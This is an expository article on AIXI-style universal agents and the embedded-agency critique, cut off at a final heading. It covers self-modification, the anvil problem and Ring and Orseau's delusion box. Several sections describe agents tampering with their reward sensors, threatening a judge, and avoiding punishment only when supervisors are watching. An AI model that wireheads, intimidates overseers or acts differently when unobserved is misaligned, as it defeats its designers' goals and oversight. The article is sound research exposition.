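# Universal agents, self-modification and the embedded agency critique

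## Universal agents and what they leave outside the world

A universal agent is an idealized learning agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its environment, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the action with the best expected outcome across all of them. The best-known example is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. It combines sequential decision theory, which describes how to choose actions when the probabilities governing the world are known, with Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, which describes how to make predictions when they are unknown. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) argued that AIXI is "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible", but acknowledged that no computer can run it.

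Since nobody can build AIXI, its use is mostly theoretical. Researchers take it, or a relative with a different goal, and work out what such an agent would do if it could reach its own reward signal or edit its own code. They have concluded, alarmingly, that an agent that seeks reward will tamper with its inputs and, more reassuringly, that an agent that seeks only knowledge will not. Both results come from models that keep some or all of the agent outside the world it acts on. Critics who work on embedded agency doubt that such results hold for real machines, which are part of the world they act on.

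### The cycle, the prior and the equation

At each step, the agent sends an action to its environment, and the environment sends back a percept, which consists of an observation, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward. Nothing else passes between them. Nonzero rewards can be rare. In an example from *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012), a chess-playing agent gets +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times. The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far, and the agent's policy is the rule that turns a history into the next action.

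Hypotheses about the environment are computer programs that take the agent's actions as input and print percepts as output. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, count a program as consistent with a history if it prints the percepts in that history when given the actions. AIXI starts with all programs and discards any that gets a percept wrong. Infinitely many programs fit any finite history, and they differ in what they print next, so AIXI weights them by the universal prior. A program $q$ that is $\ell(q)$ bits long gets the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so every extra bit halves the weight.

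Suppose two programs both fit the history, one 3 bits long and the other 5. Their weights are $2^{-3} = 1/8$ and $2^{-5} = 1/32$, so the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of the shorter. If these were the only two left, the agent would give the shorter program a probability of 0.8 and the longer one 0.2. The odds stay the same as long as both keep predicting correctly. If the shorter program made one wrong prediction, its weight would fall to zero and the longer one would have all the probability.

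Hutter writes the whole agent in one line. For an agent that lives for $m$ steps and has reached step $k$, the next action is

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1..a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1..o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. $U$ is a universal Turing machine, an abstract computer that can run any program. The last sum adds up the weights of every program $q$ that, given the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$, prints exactly the observations and rewards $o_1r_1$ to $o_mr_m$. The total serves as a probability for that future. (Strictly, one should divide by the weight of all the programs that fit the past, but the divisor is the same for every action, so it does not affect the choice.) The bracket is the total reward from now until the end of the agent's life. The alternating maxima and sums represent the planning.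 Each sum averages over the percepts that might come back, and each maximum picks the best action for its step. They alternate because the agent sees one percept before it chooses again.

The two programs from before show what the alternation does. Suppose the agent can go left or right. Both programs predict a reward of 0.3 for left. For right, the shorter program predicts 0 and the longer one predicts 1. With one step left, the expected reward is 0.3 for left and 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 for right, so the agent goes left. With two steps left, it goes right first. If the longer program is correct, the agent gets 1 at each step; if the shorter one is correct, it gets 0, switches to left and gets 0.3. The expected total is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.64, against 0.6 for going left twice. The agent explores without being told to, because what it learns at the first step raises its expected reward at the second.

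Many authors use a second form of the model, in which hypotheses can be probabilistic. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, by Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, gives each hypothesis $\nu$ the prior weight $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$, its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that describes it. After each percept, the agent multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability the hypothesis assigned to that percept, then rescales the weights. A hypothesis that assigned the percept a probability of one half loses half its weight relative to one that predicted it with certainty. The paper also generalizes the reward to a utility function, which can score any history. AIXI's utility function returns the reward. Knowledge-seeking agents have the same beliefs and planning method, and differ from AIXI only in scoring a history by what they learn from it.

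*From AGI to ASI* (2026) states that no agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI when the average is taken over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. Another agent may well do better in a particular environment. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe this optimality result as essentially AIXI's definition. There are few stronger guarantees. Aslanides and colleagues note that AIXI does not always explore enough to become optimal even in the long run, and that a bad prior can make it perform badly forever. According to Aslanides, in *AIXIjs*, AIXI does learn how good its own policy is, but this does not make that policy the best one.

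### Computable, incomputable, realizable

AIXI is incomputable, meaning that no program can always work out its next action and finish, so a faster computer would not help. Finding which programs fit the history requires knowing whether each will ever print the next percept, and no general method can tell a slow program from one that will run forever.

Some incomputable functions are limit computable, meaning that a program can print a series of provisional answers that get as close as one likes to the correct one, though it never signals that it has arrived. Hutter described AIXI as limit computable in 2012, but Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *On the Computability of AIXI* that, under Hutter's original definition, it is not limit computable when it plans over an infinite future. Ties are one obstacle, because although either of two equally valuable actions will do, it is hard to establish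 that their values are exactly equal. An agent avoids this problem if it accepts an action whose value is within a small margin of the best. By also changing the definition of value over an infinite future, Leike and Hutter obtained a version that is limit computable. They regard limit computability as the minimum requirement for an ideal, since an ideal that nobody can approximate cannot guide practical research.

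Cruder versions of AIXI can run on real computers. One of them, MC-AIXI-CTW, combines a data compression method with sampled look-ahead. Hutter reports that it learned tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and Pac-Man by trial and error, without being given the rules. But the computer running it was not part of the games, so even a computable agent can be as far outside its world as AIXI is.

Realizability requires the agent's hypotheses to include the process that actually generates the history, with a prior weight above zero. Game theorists call this a grain of truth. An agent that considers only the two programs above would violate the condition if a third program were the true one. The condition looks mild for AIXI, because its hypotheses include every computable environment.

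Demski and Garrabrant explain that without realizability, a Bayesian learner still has a limited guarantee on its predictions. Its total predictive loss can exceed that of any one of its hypotheses only by an amount that depends on the hypothesis's prior weight, so a 5-bit program can beat AIXI by at most about 5 bits over AIXI's lifetime. But the learner's probabilities may oscillate forever, it may get causes wrong, and the known optimality proofs for its actions no longer apply.

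Realizability becomes a problem when AIXI is part of what it has to explain. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) point out in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that AIXI is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so none of them describes a process that chooses actions as AIXI does. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) explain in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that if the environment contains a second AIXI, the first one's predictions are no longer guaranteed to converge to the truth.

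### What the model keeps outside

Demski and Garrabrant call agents of this kind "dualistic", while others call them "Cartesian" or "decoupled". The usual comparison is with a person playing a video game, who sees the screen and presses the buttons. Nothing in the game can reach the player's brain. Likewise, nothing in AIXI's environment can reach its policy, the computation that runs the policy, its memory of the history, its beliefs or its utility function.

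AIXI's policy takes the whole history as input, so percepts affect which action it selects, but they cannot change the policy itself. In a real machine, physical events can change the policy. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, mention a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its own computer. The rover has a different policy afterwards, and the AIXI equation has no term for that change.

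AIXI runs through infinitely many programs between one percept and the next without using any time, energy or space in its environment. Demski and Garrabrant stress that an agent able to store every possible environment must be much bigger than the one it acts in, whereas a real agent is smaller than its world and cannot store even one complete model of it.

AIXI also never loses or misreads an entry in its history. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, object that a real agent's memory is part of its environment, so the environment can alter it. The model protects the agent's beliefs in the same way, since the environment can shift the agent's weights by supplying percepts but can never edit a weight directly. Even some research on self-modifying agents keeps this assumption. Everitt and colleagues, for example, let their agents change their policy or their utility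 function, but not their beliefs.

Only part of AIXI's utility function lies outside the environment. The environment computes each reward and delivers it as part of the percept, while the rule that defines success as reward stays outside. The environment may well contain a lever that sets the reward to its maximum, and AIXI can learn to pull it, but no lever there can make AIXI pursue something other than reward.

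An embedded agent has none of these protections. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) describes the extreme case, in which the environment computes the agent, can modify it, and limits it in time and space. The paper first has the agent share storage with the environment, then has the environment perform all of the agent's computation. Most other researchers bring only one or two of the five parts inside the environment at a time, and a result about an agent with one part inside may still depend on the others being protected. In Ring and Orseau's fully modifiable agents, for instance, the code lies in the environment, which can overwrite it, but an infinitely fast machine outside the environment still runs it.

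### Wireheading, self-delusion and self-modification

Yampolskiy's *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* explains that the word wireheading comes from neuroscience, where it refers to direct stimulation of the brain's reward centre. In an artificial agent, it means taking control of the signal that measures success instead of achieving what the designers meant it to measure. Everitt and Hutter's *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the example of an agent that gets a reward of 1 for winning at chess and −1 for losing. A moderately intelligent agent will try to win, but a sufficiently intelligent one will realise that it can alter its sensors to always report the maximum reward.

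Self-delusion is the form of wireheading in which an agent alters its sensors, so that its percepts are changed before it receives them. Everitt and Hutter represent it as a function $d$ that maps the reward the judge gives, $\check{r}$, to the reward the agent observes, $r = d(\check{r})$. If the channel is intact, $d$ returns the judge's reward unchanged, while in the deluded chess agent it always returns 1. Ring and Orseau's delusion box is a filter that the agent can program to alter its whole observation. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard considers the box a natural way to extend the idea of wireheading to agents that have no reward signal.

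An agent can wirehead without having false percepts, although authors often use wireheading and self-delusion as synonyms. Hutter lists threatening the teacher among the ways a pure reward maximizer might get more reward. For example, a chess agent that frightens the judge into awarding it every game still accurately observes the reward the judge gives.

Self-modification is an agent changing its own policy, utility function, beliefs or memory. In a second chess example, from Everitt and colleagues, the agent submits its moves as text and finds a bug that lets it submit a command setting its utility function to 1 for every history. Its percepts remain accurate, so it can see that it is losing, but it scores the loss as a perfect result. Everitt and colleagues state that wireheading "is not a form of self-modification". If the agent had instead hacked the chess program to report wins that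 never happened, it would have changed its percepts but not itself.

Ordinary learning does not count as self-modification either. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, keeps revising which action it prefers in a given situation, but the rule that maps its history to its actions stays fixed.

A fully dualistic agent can wirehead, since its reward comes from the environment and its actions can affect the environment. It can't modify itself, because none of its actions affect the agent itself. Studying self-modification therefore requires placing at least one of the five parts inside the environment.

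## Can AIXI learn to protect its own hardware?

Suppose an impossibly powerful computer runs AIXI and controls a robot that can drop an anvil on the computer. Critics argue that AIXI could not understand why dropping the anvil is a bad idea, and might try it as an experiment, because nothing in its model of the world represents the computer as the thing that does its thinking.

Demski and Garrabrant object that AIXI's idealization removes the problems that an agent inside its world has to solve. They don't object to the amount of computing power AIXI needs, because they are content to study ideals that nobody could run, as long as those ideals help to explain agents that people could build.

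### The player and the agent inside the world

"Embedded Agency" uses two characters to explain the difference between an agent outside its environment and one inside it. Alexei plays a video game from the outside. He can work out what each series of button presses would produce and choose the best. He may explore to find out which game he is playing, but he never has to think about his own brain. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to improve. Her choice is part of that world, and she is made of the same kinds of parts as everything else in it, so the world can damage her and she can improve herself. AIXI is a good theory of how Alexei works, but nobody has an equally good theory of Emmy.

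Demski and Garrabrant divide the missing theory into four problem areas. Decision theory concerns what it means for Emmy to choose the best action when only one action will ever happen. Embedded world-models fit inside an agent but describe a larger world that contains it. Robust delegation is the problem of ensuring that a more capable successor pursues an agent's goals. Subsystem alignment is the problem of keeping an agent's own parts from working against it. The anvil problem involves embedded world-models and robust delegation.

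A complete model of the world would have to include the agent, so the agent's model of itself would have to be as big as the agent. Self-prediction can also fail because the agent acts on the prediction. If the agent would respond to any prediction of its action by doing something else, no prediction can be correct. AIXI avoids these difficulties by treating its actions as inputs from outside the environment and never modeling what produces them.

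Delegation matters because Emmy's future self is, to her, another part of the environment. Keeping her goals stable is therefore much the same task as building a successor that shares them. She also has to trust her future self without knowing exactly what it will do, as a driver plans a route through a new city without planning every turn of the wheel.

An agent's trust in its future self's reasoning is hard to justify logically. Löb's theorem shows that if a system can prove that a statement is true if it is provable, then it can prove the statement. A system that can prove this about every statement can therefore prove anything, including falsehoods. An agent that trusts its future self without justification can stay consistent, but it may put off a task forever because it can always do it later. AIXI doesn't face this problem because its policy cannot change.

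### Three charges against AIXI

Bensinger (2014), in *The Problem with AIXI*, presents the case as a dialogue. One speaker gives Bensinger's own arguments and those of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, and the other, Xia, is a fictional defender of AIXI. Bensinger makes three charges:

- **Immortalism:** AIXI expects to go on receiving percepts whatever happens to its computer.
- **Preference solipsism:** AIXI cares only about its percepts, so the rest of the world matters to it only as a source of reward.
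- **No self-improvement:** AIXI cannot value a better processor as a way of making better decisions. Programmers could reward it for upgrades, but it would then look for whatever made them press the reward button, whether or not the upgrades worked.

The charge of preference solipsism is true of AIXI by definition, because its utility function returns the reward. It is also the easiest of the three charges to separate from the rest of the design. *The Problem with AIXI* cites Daniel Dewey's proposal for agents that learn which outcomes in the world to value. But a new utility function would not change AIXI's hypotheses or its way of planning, which the other two charges concern.

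### Why no hypothesis predicts a change of policy

AIXI's hypotheses are programs that take its actions as input and output only percepts. They predict what would follow from any action, but not which action AIXI will take. No hypothesis can therefore express the prediction that AIXI's policy will be different after step 100, because that is a prediction about actions.

A more detailed program would not help, even one that contained a perfect physical simulation of the room, including the computer. A commenter on *Failures of an Embodied AIXI*, a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), considered what would happen if a laser in the simulation sliced the computer in half. The cut would break the link between the simulated computer's input and output wires. But the program would still set the voltage on the output wire to match whichever action AIXI was considering, because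 that is how actions enter the program.

AIXI's expectations about its own future actions come from the maxima in its equation. When AIXI plans at step 1, it assumes that at step 2 it will again use an accurate history to pick the best action. No percept can change this assumption, because it is part of the equation and not one of the hypotheses.

For example, suppose AIXI controls a robot for two steps. At the first step, the robot can work for a reward of 0.5 or smash its own processor for a reward of 0.6. At the second, it can pull a good lever for a reward of 1 or a bad lever for nothing. A smashed processor always pulls the bad lever. If AIXI's leading hypothesis describes only the levers correctly, AIXI expects to pull the good lever whatever it does first. It therefore expects a total of 1.5 from working and 1.6 from smashing, so it smashes the processor and gets only 0.6.

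Some of AIXI's hypotheses come close to the truth. These are programs that, after the smash, print a reward of 0 whichever lever AIXI chooses. To AIXI, this would look like a broken arm, which it can learn about. But such a program needs an extra rule, and AIXI has no evidence for that rule before the first smash. If the rule takes 10 bits, the program has about a thousandth of the weight of a simpler program without it. The expected loss from smashing is then about 0.001, far less than the extra reward of 0.1.

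Other kinds of damage are harder to imitate. If the smash erased half of AIXI's memory, its next action would be whatever its policy chose given the other half. Since AIXI is incomputable, no program can reliably compute that action.

### Training AIXI to avoid the anvil

Xia first suggests training AIXI. A supervisor could lower its reward whenever it started to lift the anvil. In a controlled laboratory, engineers could also make small, safe changes to the hardware, such as sticking a magnet to a fuse, and let AIXI see its right arm slow down.

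Bensinger doubts that this would be enough. AIXI would learn what its supervisors consider dangerous, and might correctly predict that they would overlook an unusual danger. It might learn that punishments come only when someone's hand is near the button, and try the edge of a cliff when nobody is around. It might also give some probability to a large reward at the bottom. To deter it from finding out, the expected punishment would have to be about as large as all the reward it could still earn, and avoiding that punishment might then dominate everything it did.

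Xia also proposes adding hypotheses in which the percepts stop. Bensinger replies that for any program that prints the history and then stops, there is a simpler one that prints the same history and continues. Xia points out that after 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, a good predictor may well predict 2 and then an endless run of zeros. Bensinger accepts the example but thinks that a robot's life before it reaches the cliff would look nothing like a countdown, and that every earlier run of zeros would have ended.

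Much of this applies to any learner that could die from a single mistake, such as a small child near a cliff. Bensinger answers that people see others die and conclude that they could die too, because they think of themselves as the same kind of thing. AIXI could predict in detail what an anvil would do to a human brain, but it has no way to count itself as the same kind of thing. That difference is real, but it doesn't imply that AIXI would destroy itself. AIXI would need some other source of evidence about the danger, and each of the three replies below tries to supply one or to show that AIXI can do without it.

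### A body in the world and a brain outside it

Orseau, who with Mark Ring has criticized dualistic models, still thinks that a dualistic agent can foresee being "killed". In a 2013 MIRI interview, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, he suggested treating the robot's body, including its sensors and motors, as part of the environment while leaving its brain outside. The agent can then predict that a falling anvil will destroy its body, leaving it unable to act or to receive information or reward.

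This works well for a robot controlled by radio from a computer in a safe place. It may even work when the computer is inside the robot, if the anvil crushes everything at once. The agent would be right to avoid the anvil, even though it would be wrong about why the percepts stop being useful. It could get the evidence it needs from smaller accidents, such as a cracked camera or a jammed motor.

Bensinger is not convinced by a similar argument, because AIXI might learn that it needs its motors and still expect to affect the world some other way after its whole body was destroyed, much as some people believe that brain damage impairs the mind but death frees it. AIXI could have such a belief, but Bensinger gives no reason to think it would be the simplest explanation of a long record of parts that broke and stayed broken.

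A more serious limitation is that, according to Orseau, the approach is safe only if the brain is unbreakable, does not age, and is immune to drugs, heat, acceleration and magnetic fields. If any of these protections is missing, the agent may come to compute differently from how it assumes it will. The conditions seem especially unrealistic for software, since Orseau expects future AI systems to face a huge number of attempts to alter their code. His work with Ring on agents that the environment computes assumes none of these protections.

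### Death as missing probability

Bensinger's dialogue treats programs that stop as an addition to AIXI's hypotheses. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, show that AIXI in its usual form already allows for an end to its percepts. Some programs run forever without printing another percept, and no general method can weed them out. The probabilities that AIXI assigns to the possible next percepts can therefore add up to less than 1. (The technical name for such an assignment is a semimeasure.)

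The paper interprets the shortfall as the probability of death. Death here means that no further percept arrives. The agent then takes no further action either, because its policy needs a new percept before it can choose again. If the history so far is $h$ and the agent takes action $a$, hypothesis $\nu$ gives death the probability

$$L_\nu(h,a) = 1-\sum_{e}\nu(e\mid h,a)$$

where the sum runs over every possible percept $e$. If there are only two possible percepts, and the hypothesis gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, the probability of death is 0.2.

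Martin and colleagues prove that an agent of this kind assigns death the same value as being stuck forever in a state with a reward of 0. The value of a policy is a sum of rewards multiplied by their probabilities. Neither the missing probability that represents death nor a reward of 0 adds anything to this sum, so death has a value of zero without anyone having to specify it.

As a result, adding a constant to every reward can change whether the agent prefers to live. An agent that knows the true environment and can expect a total reward of 3 over the next ten steps prefers to live, because dying now is worth 0. If its designers subtract 1 from every reward, living is worth −7 and dying is still worth 0, so it prefers to die. In ordinary reinforcement learning, such a shift would not change which policy is best. The paper proves more generally that when rewards are never negative, the agent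 avoids certain death as long as some other action has a value above zero, and when they are always negative, it seeks certain death whenever it can. Hutter's chess player, which gets −1 for a loss, would do better to die than to finish a lost game if it had no more games to play.

Martin and colleagues suggest that negative rewards might serve as a safety device, because an agent that wanted to die would have a reason to destroy itself once it became capable enough, instead of becoming ever more intelligent. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent could itself be dangerous.

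AIXI can badly underestimate the danger it faces because it does not know the true environment. Suppose it has a 10 per cent chance of dying at every step. AIXI compares this hypothesis with another that makes the same predictions about percepts but leaves out the risk. Each time AIXI survives, the odds in favour of the risky hypothesis are multiplied by 0.9. If the odds start out even, after 50 steps they are about 194 to 1 in favour of safety. Only dying would count as evidence for the risk, and AIXI cannot learn from its own death. The paper proves that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying on the path it follows goes to zero, however dangerous that path is.

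But AIXI can go on believing that an action it never takes might kill it. In the paper's example, one action is always safe and the other is a jump off a cliff. AIXI never jumps, so it never gets evidence that jumping is safe. By the same reasoning, an AIXI that had never dropped an anvil on itself would keep whatever fear of anvils its prior and other experience had given it. One that had taken many risks and survived would be more reckless.

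These results refute the strong form of the immortalism charge, that AIXI cannot represent death at all, but support the weaker charge that AIXI will tend to underestimate the danger it is in. They also concern only whether another percept arrives. If an anvil dented the computer and left it running with a different policy, that would not count as death, and the outcome of the lever example would not change.

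### Learning from actions the agent did not choose

AIXI's basic definition specifies what it does only after histories in which it chose every action itself. An off-policy history contains an action that the agent would not have chosen, for example because engineers used an electrode on the chip to make the robot turn left when AIXI had selected right. Fox, in *Anvil Problem*, notes Cole Wyeth's argument that carefully defining AIXI's behaviour after such histories may solve the problem in practice.

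Under the obvious definition, the history records what the robot did, which was to turn left. AIXI sees that turning left had the usual results and continues from there, so it learns nothing from the electrode about its own vulnerability. Wyeth compares AIXI to someone who takes over a video game from a clumsy friend and doesn't treat the friend's mistakes as part of the game's rules.

Wyeth's alternative ignores the recorded actions. At every step, the agent uses its percepts to recalculate, from the beginning, what it would have chosen each time, and treats those choices as its actions. The electrode's effect is now detectable, because the agent chose right and its camera shows the robot turning left. If this happens only when someone touches the chip, hypotheses that include this rule will predict better than those that don't. In the lever example, a few harmless experiments on the processor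 would provide evidence for the 10-bit rule before the robot could smash anything.

Wyeth proves that the modified agent copes with interference as well as AIXI copes with an ordinary feature of its environment. Let $f$ be a rule that turns the action the agent chooses into the one that actually happens, and let $\mu_f$ be the environment $\mu$ with that rule built in. Then

$$V_{\mu}^{\,f\circ\pi_{\text{off}}}=V_{\mu_f}^{\,\pi_{\text{AIXI}}}$$

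The left side is the expected reward of the modified agent when $f$ interferes with its actions. The right side is the expected reward of ordinary AIXI when the interference is one of the rules of its world. If $f$ is computable, AIXI can learn this rule like any other.

The theorem does not cover anvils, but Wyeth expects an agent that has experienced brief interference to infer that a heavy blow would cause permanent interference, and to avoid it. This is a reasonable but informal guess about a powerful learner, and it relies on engineers tampering gently with the agent before it can do any real damage. The agent must also keep a perfect record of its percepts and recalculate its past choices without error. Its memory and computation are therefore still treated as outside the world, although the link between its choices and its actions is now treated as part of it.

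### What the replies leave open

All three replies are about avoiding harm, but an agent inside its world may also need to change itself on purpose. *Failures of an Embodied AIXI* describes a game that tests this with AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI that considers only programs up to a certain length and running time. A robot with cargo worth $1 can trade it for cargo worth $100 held by another robot, Omega. Omega agrees only if it finds a simple program in the first eight memory registers of the first robot's computer that commits that robot to the trade. A short, hard-coded program can win this game, but AIXItl never can, however long it trains, because it controls only the register that holds its output.

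One commenter proposed getting round this by having AIXItl output complete new programs for the robot, with the machine restoring AIXItl from a backup after running each one. But AIXItl would still not understand that it could die, and it would have no control over the backup. According to the post, if AIXItl were given direct control of its own code, the result would no longer be AIXItl. The known guarantees would not apply to it, and nobody could be sure that its successor would still have a model of its environment.

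Wyeth's modified agent might indirectly learn to seek upgrades. A real machine could only approximately recalculate its past choices, and a faster machine would do so more accurately. After an upgrade, the agent might treat its earlier, poorer choices as interference and infer that more computing power means less interference. Wyeth could not prove that this would happen, because the approximations might not converge in an orderly way.

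Others would replace AIXI's hypotheses altogether. Bensinger favours hypotheses that describe a physical world and include a "bridge" rule linking certain physical states in that world to the agent's experiences. A blow to the agent's computer would then be an event in that world like any other. Xia objects that nobody has worked out the mathematics and that the result might be worse than AIXI. Bensinger concedes that this is a reasonable worry.

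Commenters on *Solomonoff Cartesianism*, an earlier post in Bensinger's series, argued for updateless decision theory instead. An updateless agent considers what would happen in each possible world if its algorithm gave a particular output. It would see that much less of the world would depend on its outputs after the anvil fell, and would usually count that as a loss. Critics in the discussion replied that the theory does not explain how the agent finds its own algorithm in a physical world, how it copes with a new sensor, or how it should modify itself when it is made of parts.

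For years, the case against AIXI rested mostly on examples and informal argument. Wyeth looked for a solid formal proof that AIXI fails as an embedded agent and found none. Wyeth and Hutter then set out to supply one, starting with a variant of AIXI that predicts its own actions as well as its percepts.

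## The delusion box and the four agents offered it

A delusion box changes only what the agent observes. Unlike a falling anvil, it leaves the agent's computer intact, so even an agent wholly separate from its world can predict what the box will do. Anja Heinisch, who studied versions of AIXI with utility functions in place of rewards, notes in *Save the Princess* (2013) that the box is one of the few examples of wireheading compatible with AIXI's dualism.

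Ring and Orseau offered the delusion box to four universal agents. They argued that the agents seeking reward, a fixed goal or correct predictions would all use it to deceive themselves, but that the agent seeking knowledge would not. They concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for an artificial general intelligence.

### A filter the agent can program

Ring and Orseau split the environment into an inner environment, which is the world the designers care about, and a delusion box that sits between that world and the agent. Each action has two components, $a_t=\langle d_t, a^e_t\rangle$. The inner environment responds to $a^e_t$ with an observation $o^e_t$. The other component, $d_t$, is a program. The box runs it on that observation, and the agent receives the result:

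$$o_t=d_t(o^e_t)$$

At first the box runs a program that passes every observation through unchanged. A cleaning robot could replace this with a program that turns every camera image into a picture of a tidy room. The inner environment has no access to the program, which keeps the model simple and reflects how much control an agent has over its immediate surroundings. The box represents any such shortcut, including reprogramming the hardware that delivers reward.

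The agent does not know in advance that its actions have two components, so it has to learn about the box as it would anything else in its environment. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored enough to give the box's existence as high a probability as their arguments require, and they do not model how it discovers the box.

In *Universal agents and utility functions*, Heinisch describes the filter as distorting percepts before they enter the memory from which the agent calculates its utility. The filter cannot change the agent's beliefs, what is already in memory, or the rule that scores a history.

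### Four goals

All four agents learn and plan as AIXI does, but each has its own utility function and its own horizon function, which sets how much the score at each future step counts.

| Agent | Utility of a history | Which future scores count |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The latest reward, from 0 to 1 | Every step up to a horizon of $m$ steps, equally |
| Goal-seeking | 1 at the step when the observations meet the goal, which can happen only once; otherwise 0 | Every step, but each step of delay halves the value |
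| Prediction-seeking | 1 if the agent correctly predicted its latest observation; otherwise 0 | Every step up to a horizon of $m$ steps, equally |
| Knowledge-seeking | $-\rho(h)$, minus the prior probability of the history | Only the step that lies $m$ steps ahead |

AIXI is a reward-seeking agent that uses the universal prior. The knowledge-seeking agent's utility depends on $\rho(h)$, the total prior weight of all the programs that fit the history $h$. A lower $\rho(h)$ means that the agent has ruled out more possibilities.

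Suppose that only the 3-bit and 5-bit programs from the earlier example still fit. Then $\rho(h)$ is 1/8 + 1/32 = 5/32, and the agent's utility is about −0.156. An experiment for which both programs predict the same result leaves its utility unchanged. If the programs predict different results, the agent has a 0.8 chance of being left with the 3-bit program and a utility of −1/8, and a 0.2 chance of being left with the 5-bit program and a utility of −1/32. The expected utility is then about −0.106, so the agent prefers the experiment that distinguishes the two programs.

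### Why three of the agents use the box

Statement 1 of the paper is that the reward-seeking agent will use the box. Reward is part of the observation, so the agent can send the box a program that sets every reward to 1, the maximum.

Let $P$ be the probability the agent gives to the box's existence, and $r$ the average reward it expects per step if the box exists and it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least $P$ per step, even if the attempt earns nothing when there is no box. Not using it is worth at most $Pr+(1-P)$, which generously assumes that the agent would earn the maximum reward in any world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box once

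$$P>Pr+(1-P),\qquad\text{that is, once}\qquad P>\frac{1}{2-r}$$

If the agent expects an average reward of 0.5 without the box, it needs to be more than 1/1.5 (about 67 per cent) sure that the box exists. If it expects 0.9, it needs to be about 91 per cent sure, because it has less to gain from the box.

Ring and Orseau say only that the agent will use the box no later than this point, and it may well do so much earlier. Suppose the agent would earn 0.9 per step without using a box, whether or not one exists, plans over 100 steps, and can tell from one failed attempt that there is no box. An attempt then risks one step's reward for a chance at 100 steps of maximum reward, so it is worthwhile once the agent is about 8 per cent sure that the box exists. A longer horizon lowers this threshold, though an agent that explores too little may never suspect that there is a box.

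Two small programs illustrate the statement. Everitt and Hutter built a model with 20 states, each combining one of five world conditions with one of four settings of the agent's reward sensor. The sensor could report the true reward, reverse its sign, always report −3 or always report 3. The reward-seeking agent always chose a state in which the sensor reported 3. Aslanides built a grid with a tile that lets the agent replace all its rewards with the largest integer that JavaScript can safely handle, about $10^{16}$. The designers deliberately included the shortcut in both programs, so the programs show what the theory implies but do not test whether an agent would discover a shortcut by itself.

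According to Statement 2, the goal-seeking agent will also use the box. Suppose it needs ten steps to reach its goal without the box, but the box could display the required observations in three. Reaching the goal without the box is worth at most $2^{-10}$, and using the box is worth at least $P\times2^{-3}$, so the agent will use the box once $P$ exceeds $2^{-7}$, or about 0.8 per cent. In general, the threshold is $2^{\,s-l}$, where $s$ is the number of steps needed with the box and $l$ the number needed without it. Each step saved halves the threshold because it doubles the value of reaching the goal. If the box saves no time, the argument gives the agent no reason to use it.

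This agent is vulnerable because its goal refers only to observations. If its designers want a bridge and define success as seeing a finished bridge, a picture of one also counts as success.

Statement 3 concerns the prediction-seeking agent, which can discard at least half of the remaining weight of its hypotheses each time it makes a wrong prediction. It therefore makes about $-\log_2\rho(q)$ mistakes before it learns to predict an environment $q$. In a complicated world with a prior weight of $2^{-1000}$, it could make about 1,000 mistakes. But the possible worlds that contain a delusion box have a much larger combined weight. If that weight is $2^{-20}$, the agent needs only about 20 mistakes to learn that it has a box. It can then program the box to show an endless run of zeros and predict each one without learning how the inner environment works.

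Ring and Orseau compare the reward-seeking agent to a drug user, except that the agent can still reason and perceive. It can overwrite the reward and leave the rest of the observation alone. The agents that seek a goal or correct predictions have to overwrite the observations themselves, which blinds them to the world. A later paper, *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), makes the related point that an agent has less reason to corrupt an observation it also needs for choosing its actions. If a separate sensor supplies the information for calculating reward, the agent can corrupt that sensor and still perceive the world accurately.

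### Why the knowledge-seeking agent does not rely on it

Statement 4 is that the optimal knowledge-seeking agent will not consistently use the box. Suppose the 3-bit and 5-bit programs both describe worlds with a delusion box and differ only in the inner environment. If the agent tells the box to print zeros, both programs predict zeros, so neither drops out and the agent's utility stays at −5/32. If it lets the real observations through and performs an experiment for which the programs predict different results, one of them will drop out and its utility will rise to −1/8 or −1/32.

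The same argument applies in general. The box's output can help the agent rule out worlds without a box, but not distinguish between worlds with one. As long as the agent relies on the box, $\rho(h)$ cannot fall below the combined weight of all worlds with a box. Only observations of the inner environment can bring $\rho(h)$ down towards the weight of the true world.

In his interview with MIRI, Orseau explained more simply that an agent cannot fake knowledge because it already knows whatever it would insert. A reward-seeking agent values a reward of 1 equally whoever produced it, but an agent learns nothing from a message it wrote itself. Orseau was not certain, but thought that knowledge-seeking might be the only non-trivial goal with this property. Everitt and Hutter cite a related theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality, which implies that altering a signal can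 never make it more informative about its source.

Seeking knowledge is different from seeking only to predict. Orseau describes a trap in which every observation is the same whatever the agent does. An agent that wanted only to predict its future perfectly could do so by jumping in. The knowledge-seeking agent would have no reason to, because the trap would teach it nothing about the world outside.

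### How much Statement 4 establishes

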